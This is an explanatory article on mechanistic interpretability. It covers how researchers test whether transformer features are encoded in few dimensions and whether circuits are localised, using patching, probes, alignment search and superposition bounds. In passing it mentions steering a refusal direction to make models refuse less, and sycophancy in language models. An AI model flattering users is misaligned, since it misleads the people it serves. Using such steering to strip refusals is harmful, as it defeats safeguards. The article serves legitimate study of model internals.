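# Measuring whether transformer circuits are small: compact features and localised computation

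## What does it mean to call a feature or a circuit compact?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal computations of neural networks to explain how the networks produce their outputs. Much of their work is on transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many of their findings are that something inside a model is small. For example, they report that a model represents a concept along a single direction of its internal state, or that a couple of dozen of its parts perform a task. These two claims need different experiments, because a model could represent a fact in one dimension while a hundred parts help to compute it.

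### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at every token position. This vector starts as an embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table, and each layer adds the result of its computation to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and is the only way the layers affect one another. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

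Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at this and earlier positions. It then uses those weights to sum "value" vectors from the same positions, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the stream. An MLP works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a large set of neurons and adding the output to the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads usually route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

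Since every part adds its output, the stream at any depth is a sum:

stream after layer L = embedding + all head outputs up to L + all MLP outputs up to L

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the input of any later part into contributions from each earlier part, then change one contribution and leave the others alone. A normalisation step rescales the vector before each part takes it in, but for a fixed input this mostly reweights the contributions. A part that adds a contribution is a writer, a part that takes the stream as its input is a reader, and an edge connects one writer to one reader. Attention heads and MLPs are both writers and readers. A component is any part that researchers can intervene on separately, and a circuit is a subset of components and edges said to produce some behaviour.

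*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) measures the size of the whole graph by counting edges from writers to readers. The writers are the token embedding, every head and every MLP. The readers are each layer's attention input, each layer's MLP input and the final logits. Each reader has an edge from every writer upstream of it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 writers and 12 + 12 + 1 = 25 readers. The first attention input has one edge, the logits have 157, and the total across all readers is 2,041. The same rule gives 43,993 edges for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

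Other counting rules give different edge totals for the same model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) gives 32,491 possible edges for GPT-2 small, which is the total when every head has separate inputs for its query, key and value.

The choice of component is also debatable. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the weights of attention layers into learned pieces and finds that these usually span several heads, even for a behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token. Senthil Kumar's graph treats an entire MLP, with its thousands of neurons, as one component, so the edge count excludes any computation inside the MLP.

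### Swapping one activation for another

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small handles sentences of this form, a task they call indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

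They measured performance mainly by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and it was positive 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name over the other. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, since it also depends on the many other words that can follow "to", which the logit difference ignores. The choice of measure can also change where an effect seems to be. When Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for where a larger GPT-2 model recalls facts, the last token of the subject seemed more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

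Changing one word gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer is now "John", but the length, grammar and remaining words are the same. The original sentence is the clean prompt and the changed one is the corrupted prompt. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on the other prompt, replaces a chosen activation with the saved one, and measures how much the logit difference changes once the later layers have recomputed. Path patching restricts the replacement to chosen routes between components.

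Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the model needs that activation to keep its answer. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

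Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds the components that identify the politician. It misses any component that makes the answer a country, because that component's activation is the same in both runs. A different corrupted prompt may therefore yield a different circuit.

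Ablation is the blunter relative of patching. The researcher removes what a component or edge carries by putting something uninformative in its place: zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a corrupted prompt. To test a proposed circuit, one ablates everything outside it and sees how much of the behaviour survives. The surviving share is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

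f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, "full" is the intact model and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. Say the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on the Mary prompt. With every activation replaced by its corrupted value, the model favours John, and the difference is −2.5. With only the circuit left intact it is 2.3. Then f = (2.3 + 2.5) / (3.5 + 2.5) = 4.8 / 6 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the swing between the two.

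This standard is stricter than getting the answer right. With the same numbers, a circuit at f = 0.5 would have a logit difference of 0.5 and would still give Mary the higher logit. The value of f can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads that lower the correct name's logit, and a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model.

### Two claims about smallness

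A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's intermediate computation, that the model's activations encode. In the Mary and John task, one candidate feature is the identity of the repeated name.

A feature has a compact encoding if its value sits in one or a few dimensions at a stated place in the model. A dimension here can be any direction in the vector space, not just a coordinate axis. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, because one could rotate it and every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. So a feature can involve every coordinate of the stream and still be one-dimensional. If its direction is φ and the stream is h, its value is the projection φ·h.

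Researchers also measure compactness by counting entries in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained on the activations at one place in a model, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction that researchers can try to match with a concept. A feature is compact in this sense if one or a few entries capture it.

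Computation is localised when a few components, or a few edges, carry most of the effect. For a feature, this can apply upstream, to the components that produce it, or downstream, to the components that use it to produce behaviour. Either side may be localised without the other. One head might write the identity of the repeated name and thirty later components read it, or thirty components might each contribute a little to a value that only one head uses. "The circuit for this feature is small" can refer to either side, and an experiment on one does not establish whether the other is localised.

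A computation can also be localised without its encoding being compact. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head often works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, so a single head can write something that takes dozens of dimensions to describe. The MIB benchmark separates the two questions, with one track for finding the components and connections that matter to a task and another for finding a concept inside a hidden vector.

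Reading a feature's value off a few dimensions is a first step towards showing that its encoding is compact, but it is not enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that an outside observer can decode from information that later computation uses. Researchers usually test for use by selectively changing or removing the information and checking whether later states or behaviour change as expected. Even a successful intervention leaves open whether the model also represents the feature elsewhere. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where adding or removing one direction in the residual stream steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. This does not show that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal. A claim that a feature is encoded *only* in certain dimensions also needs a test of what information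 about the feature remains after those dimensions are removed.

To test the upstream claim, the researcher measures the feature itself, patching one writer at a time and recording how far φ·h moves, whatever happens to the final answer. Finding the feature in the stream does not replace this test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes preserving a value from computing a new one: an encoding that faithfully stores many yes-or-no inputs does not also compute "both A and B" for any pair of them. Some layer has to compute that, and the encoding alone does not reveal which.

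Testing the downstream claim requires intervening on later components individually. Changing a feature in the residual stream changes the input of every later component at once, so if the answer flips, one component or fifty could have caused the change. The researcher has to change the feature in one component's input, keep its original value in the others' inputs, and measure the output.

The claim that a feature or a circuit involves only a few components is partly a claim that the other components contribute little. Finding one head with a large effect does not show that the computation is localised, because many small effects elsewhere may add up to more. One also has to ablate the rest and check that little changes.

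### Why anyone cares about size

The practical argument for small circuits is mostly that they have few enough subsets to test. Proving that no smaller part of a circuit would do the same job requires testing its subsets. Senthil Kumar calculates that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs of edges, which a computer can run through, whereas one of 400 edges has 2^400 subsets, a number with 121 digits. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 heads and so about 67 million subsets, of which they tested only a sample. Most published circuit sizes come without such a proof. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically claim only to have found a set of components that suffices, not the smallest one.

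A small circuit is also easier to look at. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trains models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. One of the resulting circuits chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. It is small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is as small as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The first MLP writes two values at the opening quote. One marks that a quote is there, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later head uses the first value to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The encoding, production and reading are all compact in this circuit.

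Even so, Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and they spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits to find out what the nodes did. The better evidence of understanding came from a prediction about another circuit, which has 7 nodes and 4 edges and tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the whole context. If so, a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The full, unpruned model made this error when they tested it.

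## How can one test whether a feature is compactly encoded?

The easiest test is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations h from one place in the model, labels each with the feature's value, and fits a weight vector w so that w·h predicts the label. The researcher then scores the probe on examples left out of the fit. An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers the feature.

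A difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations over examples that have the feature, averages them over examples that lack it, and subtracts one average from the other. The result includes everything that differs between the two groups on average. For example, if the true statements in a dataset are also shorter than the false ones, the direction mixes truth with length.

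Both methods always return a single direction, so neither measures how many dimensions matter. Researchers can test that by varying the number of dimensions they keep and tracking the score. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* for hierarchies such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia. They estimated a linear map from a model's activation for a child ("Tokyo") to its later activation for the parent ("Japan"), then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent. The inversion keeps only the k strongest components of the map, which confines all the parents' directions to k dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the directions identified the right parent most often when k was roughly 150 to 250. Adding and subtracting them also changed the model's answer as intended most often in that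 range. Many parents share these k dimensions, and each parent still has one direction within them, so the result does not mean that "part of Japan" takes 200 dimensions.

The results depended heavily on how the direction was found. On the same model, directions from the inverted map identified the right parent 75% of the time and changed the answer 56% of the time, compared with 40% and 16% for directions from class averages. A test may therefore fail because the direction was badly chosen.

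The directions also worked better for reading than for steering. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, they identified the parent 80% of the time, but steering with them changed the answer only 12% of the time.

### Why an accurate probe is weak evidence

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that an accurate probe is consistent with two very different kinds of encoding. In one, the feature is among the main directions along which the activations vary. In the other, the network has expanded its input into many nonlinear functions, and the feature is one of many things that a weighted sum of them happens to recover. With enough such functions, even random ones, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, so a probe can succeed on a feature that the network never learned.

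In a simulation, two hidden numbers passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. At a width of 1,024, the probe was essentially perfect whether or not the network had been trained, but the reverse prediction, from the two numbers to the activations, gave different results. The two numbers explained about 20% of the activations' variance in the untrained network, 78% in a network trained to report them, and 99% when the training also penalised large weights.

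They then tested pretrained vision models. In DINOv3, a probe for the positions of objects in a drawn scene explained 88% of the variance in those positions, while the positions explained 18% of the variance in the activations. With random weights, the positions explained only 2% of the variance in the activations. Training had added structure, but most of the variation in the activations was unrelated to the probed features.

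The backwards test is too strict for this kind of compactness because a language model's residual stream carries many features at once. One feature could lie along a single direction and still explain little of the total variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure undercounts such features, and they did not test language models. But their argument against relying on probe accuracy doesn't depend on that measure.

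A probe direction can affect a model's answers and still be a poor guide to which sparse autoencoder features affect them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe direction for truth in Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. Removing the direction from the residual stream flipped the answer on 18% of statements, so the direction had a causal effect. To look for that effect among the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, they ranked the features by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature, as estimated from gradients. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

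In ablation tests, removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 12% of answers. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped only 6%, even though this removed more than twice as much of the activation. Removing 16 random features flipped about 1%. Alignment probably did worse because it ignores how strongly a feature fires. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by alignment and activation together, removing them flipped nearly 18%. These results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder, but in this case a researcher could not have found the features that carry the direction's effect by inspecting the probe's weights.

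### Swapping one direction

A stronger test changes the feature's value and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Let h_A and h_B be the activations at the same place on two prompts, and let φ be a direction of length 1. The patched activation for prompt B is

h′ = h_B + (φ·h_A − φ·h_B) φ

The term in brackets is the difference between the two projections. Adding it along φ changes the activation's component in that direction to its value from prompt A and leaves everything perpendicular to φ as it was in prompt B. If φ encodes the feature and the model uses it, the output should change as though only the feature had changed.

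In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) applied this to the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero) write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Later heads use this signal to attend to the name that isn't repeated. The two prompts in each pair therefore differ only in the order of the names. One begins "Mary and John went to the store" and the other "John and Mary went to the store", and John gives the object in both. Swapping the position signal should make the model pick John instead of Mary.

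To find φ they used distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues had developed. The search starts from a random direction, or from several perpendicular ones if the feature may need more than one dimension. It swaps the activations' components along those directions between pairs of prompts, compares the resulting output with the one the hypothesis predicts, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. Because the search fits the directions to the outputs they are supposed to explain, it can overfit, so the swap has to work on examples not used in the search.

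In the residual stream after layer 8, swapping the learned direction made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name on 75% of held-out prompts, while swapping the entire 768-dimensional vector did so on 55%. The single direction changed the answer more often because the search selects for large effects, and it found a direction that moves the answer further than the full natural difference between the prompts does.

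Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of finding such subspaces in their benchmark's track for concepts inside hidden vectors. Each task comes with a causal model, a hypothesis about the language model's intermediate steps. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the language model works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. A method proposes which dimensions encode each variable in the causal model. The benchmark swaps the values of those dimensions between prompts and measures how often the language model's output matches the causal model's output after the same swap. On most tasks, the score is this percentage, called interchange intervention accuracy.

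Distributed alignment search did best on nearly every variable. For the position of the answer in Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 77% across layers. A learned selection of raw coordinates averaged 63%, a selection of principal components 52%, and a selection of sparse-autoencoder features 51%. Swapping the whole vector gave 44%. Across the benchmark, sparse-autoencoder features were no better than raw coordinates. The comparison somewhat favoured distributed alignment search, because it could fit its directions to the variable while the other methods had to choose from a fixed set. Mueller and colleagues treat its score as an upper bound for the others.

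No method did well on the carried digit in two-digit addition. Every method stayed at chance in Gemma, and the best result in Llama 3.1 8B was 65%. The models may never compute a carry, or they may encode it in a way that no flat subspace captures.

A high score in this track doesn't measure compactness, because the score ignores the number of dimensions. At the best layer, swapping the whole vector transferred the answer letter 100% of the time in both Gemma and Llama. This shows where the model encodes the letter, but showing that the letter takes up only a few dimensions requires finding a small subspace that works about as well.

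### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues also showed that a swap along a learned direction can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first encodes the feature, being 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later part of the model uses it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. So h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and this activation does not affect which answer the model gives.

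The next swap is along the diagonal, φ = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 · φ = (1, 1) to h_B. The patched activation is (0, 1). The second coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, which changes the answer. Swapping either coordinate alone, or both together, would have left the answer unchanged. The diagonal swap changes it because the activations differ in the first coordinate, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch uses that difference to change the second coordinate, which is normally dormant but does affect the output.

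Searching for a feature's direction in an MLP can give misleading results because much of the neuron activity has no effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect its output. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP in the Mary and John task, but distributed alignment search found a direction among its neurons along which swapping activity cut the logit difference by 47%. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the cut fell to 13.5%. When they swapped the activity of all the neurons, the logit difference rose by 8%. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

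Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". One of their objections is that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail the test. They use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper, which copies its input x into three hidden units as (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, but its direction is partly disconnected because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With that part removed, a swap that should change the output from 1 to 5 changes it only to 1.8. They also point out that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer just 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several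 components often contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of this size would together flip the answer.

The toy example does show that the decomposition is an unreliable test by itself, but the result of swapping all the neurons is harder to explain away. If the direction carried a signal that the model normally uses, that swap should have transferred it too, unless something else in the MLP cancelled it exactly. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but find it implausible as a general account of MLPs.

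Patches to the residual stream are less exposed to this problem. Everything that earlier layers compute at a token position passes through the stream there, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch. Makelov and colleagues also checked their residual-stream direction against the three later heads that mainly use the position signal. Removing the part of the direction that those heads ignore barely weakened the swap: it reduced the logit difference by 128% of its original value, compared with 141% before. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

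### Testing at values the model really produces

Even in the residual stream, an edit can push a feature to a value that no ordinary input would give it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined two published sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. One responds to entities that the model has learned about, such as a famous film, and the other to unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature, by adding its direction to the stream at about twice the length of the stream vector, raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

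This steering drove the feature to about 118, but on unedited prompts it never went above 32. Che and Li instead set it to 15.5, a high but natural value, only at the last token of the entity's name. The rate of declining went from 37% to 38.5%, a change within the margin of error. Setting the feature to 118 at the same token brought the rate to 49%.

The known-entity feature failed a different test. The model answers questions about the game *Battlefield Play4Free* more accurately when the prompt uses the full name instead of "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the feature's value recovered none of it.

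Che and Li turn this approach into three measurements. Each pair of prompts has a target c₁, on which the behaviour is more common, and a comparison c₀. Z₁ and Z₀ are the feature's natural values on them, and Y(c, z) is the average behaviour on prompts c with the feature set to z. The natural contrast is Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀). Then

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

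rescue = [Y_UR − Y_U] / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison prompt and measures how much of the behaviour appears. Removal makes the opposite swap and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. For rescue, the researcher first damages the behaviour with an edit at an earlier layer, which gives Y_U, then leaves that edit in place and restores the feature at a later layer, which gives Y_UR. The ratio is the share of the damage that the restoration undoes. Che and Li treat installation as a measure of whether the feature suffices for the behaviour, and the larger of removal and rescue as a measure of how much the model uses the feature.

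In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the feature was a difference-of-means direction between known and unknown entities, tested on 400 pairs of questions. The model declined to answer 120 of the known-entity questions and 299 of the unknown-entity questions, so Δ is 179 questions. Installing the unknown value in the known-entity questions raised the number declined from 120 to 280, so installation is 160/179 = 0.89. Installing the known value in the unknown-entity questions lowered the number declined from 299 to 287, so removal is 12/179 = 0.07. The earlier edit lowered the number of unknown-entity questions declined from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised it to 262, so rescue is 13/50 = 0.26.

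| What Che and Li tested | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features, decoder update | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 147 agreement features, encoder-constrained update | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

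The two published features transferred little. The uncertainty is wide with 148 pairs. For the unknown-entity feature, the data are consistent with anything from no installation effect to about a third of the contrast, but not with the large role that the steering result suggests.

In Llama, supplying the direction's value is nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it has little effect. The rescue score was only 0.26, which counts against spare copies of the feature elsewhere as the explanation, because restoring one copy should then be enough. Gemma shows the opposite pattern. Removing the value eliminates most of the contrast, but supplying it produces only about a quarter, so the direction seems to need something else alongside it. Che and Li caution that later layers may compensate for an edit, which would make removal and rescue look weaker than they should. The results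 don't support the claim that either model keeps the feature in this one direction.

An edit at one token can miss most of a feature's role. In a control experiment with a refusal direction in Gemma, setting the direction to its natural "refuse" value at one layer and token raised refusals by 29 percentage points. Removing the direction at that layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points.

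The strongest result concerned grammar in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, which has to prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Samuel Marks and colleagues had annotated sparse-autoencoder features involved in this choice, and Che and Li tested 147 of them, spread over six layers, as one set. On nouns not used in the annotation, installing the set and removing it each reproduced about 95% of the natural contrast, and rescue was 0.88. Random sets of the same size had very little effect.

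These scores depend on how the researcher writes the values into the model. The decoder update adds each feature's direction to the stream in proportion to the requested change. Because the directions overlap, running the autoencoder on the edited stream gives feature values slightly off target. The encoder-constrained update searches for an edit that brings these values almost exactly on target, but with it installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. The more exact edit changed the stream in a less natural way, and later layers take the stream itself as input, not the autoencoder's features.

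It is unclear how compact the set is. The set averages about 25 features per layer, for a distinction that needs only one bit. The test scores all 147 features together, so it does not show how many the model needs.

### From the encoding to the components

If a direction scores high on installation, removal and rescue at natural values, that is good evidence that the model encodes the feature along it and uses it. But all three edits act on the residual stream, after many components have added their contributions to it.

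On the Mary and John task, Wu and colleagues trained a single direction for name position at several points around layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The swap produced the predicted answer 11% of the time in the stream entering the layer, 48% in the output of the layer's attention heads, and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. So the encoding fits in one dimension, and layer 8's attention writes much of it. But when they repeated the search inside each of the layer's 12 heads separately, every head scored 0%. The two heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out in this layer scored less than 20% together, and the score kept rising as Wu and colleagues added the others.

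A head can contribute to the signal and still score 0%, because interchange accuracy counts only flipped answers, and a head that supplies a fifth of the signal will rarely flip one alone. The direction in the residual stream would look the same whether most of the signal came from two heads or was spread across all twelve.

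## Why can a compactly encoded feature be produced or read by many components?

The residual stream holds only the sum of what components write to it, and the model's answer often depends on the sum of what later components compute from it. Many different sets of components can produce the same sums.

Suppose a model encodes a feature along one direction φ of length 1, so its value is z = φ·h. Each later component that reads the feature multiplies z by a fixed weight and adds the result to the logit difference:

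effect of the feature = w₁z + w₂z + … = (w₁ + w₂ + …) z

A feature z has one reader in model A, with a weight of 1, and 100 readers in model B, with a weight of 0.01 each. The weights sum to 1 in both models, so the feature's effect is always z.

A probe scores the same on both models because their activations are the same. Raising z by 2 raises the logit difference by 2 in both. Swapping the activations' components along φ between two prompts also gives the same results in both. The results differ only when a researcher intervenes on the readers separately. Removing one reader eliminates 100% of the effect in model A and 1% in model B. Keeping 90% of the effect takes 1 reader in model A and 90 in model B.

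Model C has one reader with a weight of 0.5 and 100 readers with a weight of 0.005 each. A search for important components would find the first reader immediately, since its effect is 100 times that of any other. But that reader accounts for only half the total effect, and keeping 90% of the total takes at least 81 readers.

In a real transformer, the components that read a feature often respond nonlinearly to their input, and later components can compensate for a missing one, so the effects of removing readers one at a time need not add up to 100%.

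Many components can also write the feature, because the value of z in the stream is the sum of φ·(output) over all the components that write to it. One component could add 1 to z, or 100 components could add 0.01 each, and z would increase by the same amount. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a case like this for one form of sycophancy, which has a concentrated encoding but no dedicated attention head.

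### Four combinations

These constructed examples cover the four combinations of compact or spread encoding with localised or spread computation:

| | Localised computation | Spread computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Compact encoding** | One neuron writes "a quotation is open" along one direction, and one head reads it. | 100 neurons each write a hundredth of the same value along that direction, and 100 heads each read it with a weight of 0.01. |
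| **Spread encoding** | The identity of a word takes up 64 dimensions, and one head copies all 64 to the next position. | The identity of a word takes up the same 64 dimensions, and eight heads copy eight dimensions each. |

In the bottom-left example, a single head does all the copying, but swapping any one dimension has little effect. A researcher who tested only single directions would therefore miss this simple circuit.

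A common behaviour called induction could fit this description. The model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe how one head could do this using many dimensions to match the tokens and many more to copy the result. In an 18-layer language model, they found a continuous range between attention behaviours that move a single dimension of information and those that move many, so the boundary between the rows of the table is a matter of degree.

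### Storing features and reading them

A model can encode more features than it has dimensions if their directions are allowed to overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress a list of features and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features if the features were often active together. If each feature was rarely active, the network kept more of them, along directions that were not perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition causes interference, in which an active feature makes features with overlapping directions appear weakly active too.

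The number of dimensions needed depends on how later components have to recover the features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are active at once. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice. But the recovery procedure is nonlinear. It searches all the feature lists consistent with the activation for the one with the smallest total size, whereas a neuron or an attention head starts with weighted sums of the residual stream. If weighted sums have to recover every feature to within a fixed error, Garg and colleagues prove that order k² log m dimensions suffice and order (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary.

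The k² comes from adding up interference. When a component reads feature i, it gets the true value plus a small contribution from each other active feature, in proportion to the overlap. Even if all these contributions have the same sign, their sum stays below an error ε when each overlap is below ε/k. Random directions achieve overlaps below μ for every pair of features once the number of dimensions is of order (log m)/μ². Substituting μ = ε/k gives k² log m / ε². The lower bound shows that no choice of directions needs far fewer dimensions. Adding a bias and an activation function to the component that reads the feature doesn't help much either.

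That guarantee covers every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) instead requires a high chance of success on a given combination. The contributions then have mixed signs and partly cancel, and on the order of k log m dimensions are enough.

The difference is large at realistic sizes. Suppose there are a million features, 20 of them active, with values of at most 1, and errors must stay below 0.5. With random directions and a 1% chance of failure, the formula from Garg and colleagues' proof gives about 103,000 dimensions, while Vompa's gives about 3,100 if there is no other noise. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for Vompa's guarantee but far too few for Garg and colleagues'.

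Neither formula includes the number of components that read the feature. Once a weighted sum can recover a feature, any later component with the right weights can read it, and a hundred readers require no more dimensions in the residual stream than one. A compact encoding therefore doesn't limit how many components can use the feature.

Garg and colleagues also point out that a model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another. For example, suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A reader with weights (1, −1) recovers "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with the "cat" vector is 1 and with the "happy" vector is 0. A reader with weights (0, 1) recovers "happy" perfectly. Adding the writing vector (1, 0) to the stream raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged, whereas adding the reading vector (1, −1) raises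 the "cat" reading by 2 and lowers the "happy" reading by 1.

To test which components write a feature, an experiment should measure how far each one moves the residual stream along the feature's reading direction, while an experiment that adds the feature to the stream should use its writing direction. Garg and colleagues prove that these two directions can be nearly perpendicular. But if both vectors must have length close to 1, they must point in nearly the same direction.

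### Computing features

A network can compute a new feature, such as "wet and cold", from the features "wet" and "cold". Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing many such features at once takes far more neurons than storing them.

In their main problem, a network takes a list of yes-or-no features, of which only a few are active, and computes m new features, each the AND of two specified inputs. They prove that the network needs at least order m log m parameters and order √(m log m) neurons. Representing m features without computing them can take as few as order log m neurons.

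If m = 1,000,000, log₂ m is about 20. Ignoring constants, computing the features takes about √(1,000,000 × 20) ≈ 4,500 neurons, while representing them takes about 20 neurons.

The parameter bound comes from counting the versions of the problem that one network architecture must solve by changing only its parameters. Each version needs its own parameter setting, because two versions with the same parameters would get the same outputs, and at least one set of outputs would be wrong. Reordering the m outputs alone gives m! versions, and telling them apart takes log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m. Three outputs have 6 orders, so two bits are too few because they have only 4 settings. A million outputs need about 18.5 million bits.

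If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the bound on bits becomes a bound on parameters. If the network also has a fixed number of layers, each with n × n weights, then n² must be at least of order m log m, which gives the bound on neurons. The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes. Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that are wrong on some fraction of inputs by counting only versions of the problem that differ on enough inputs to be told apart despite the errors.

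This bound concerns many features computed together, and **it does not imply that the computation of any single feature is spread out**. A network could reserve one neuron for "wet and cold" and use superposition for the other 999,999 features. With 4,500 neurons for a million features, neurons do have to be shared. If every feature uses at least one neuron, the average neuron serves at least 222 features. But this sharing does not mean that each feature uses many neurons.

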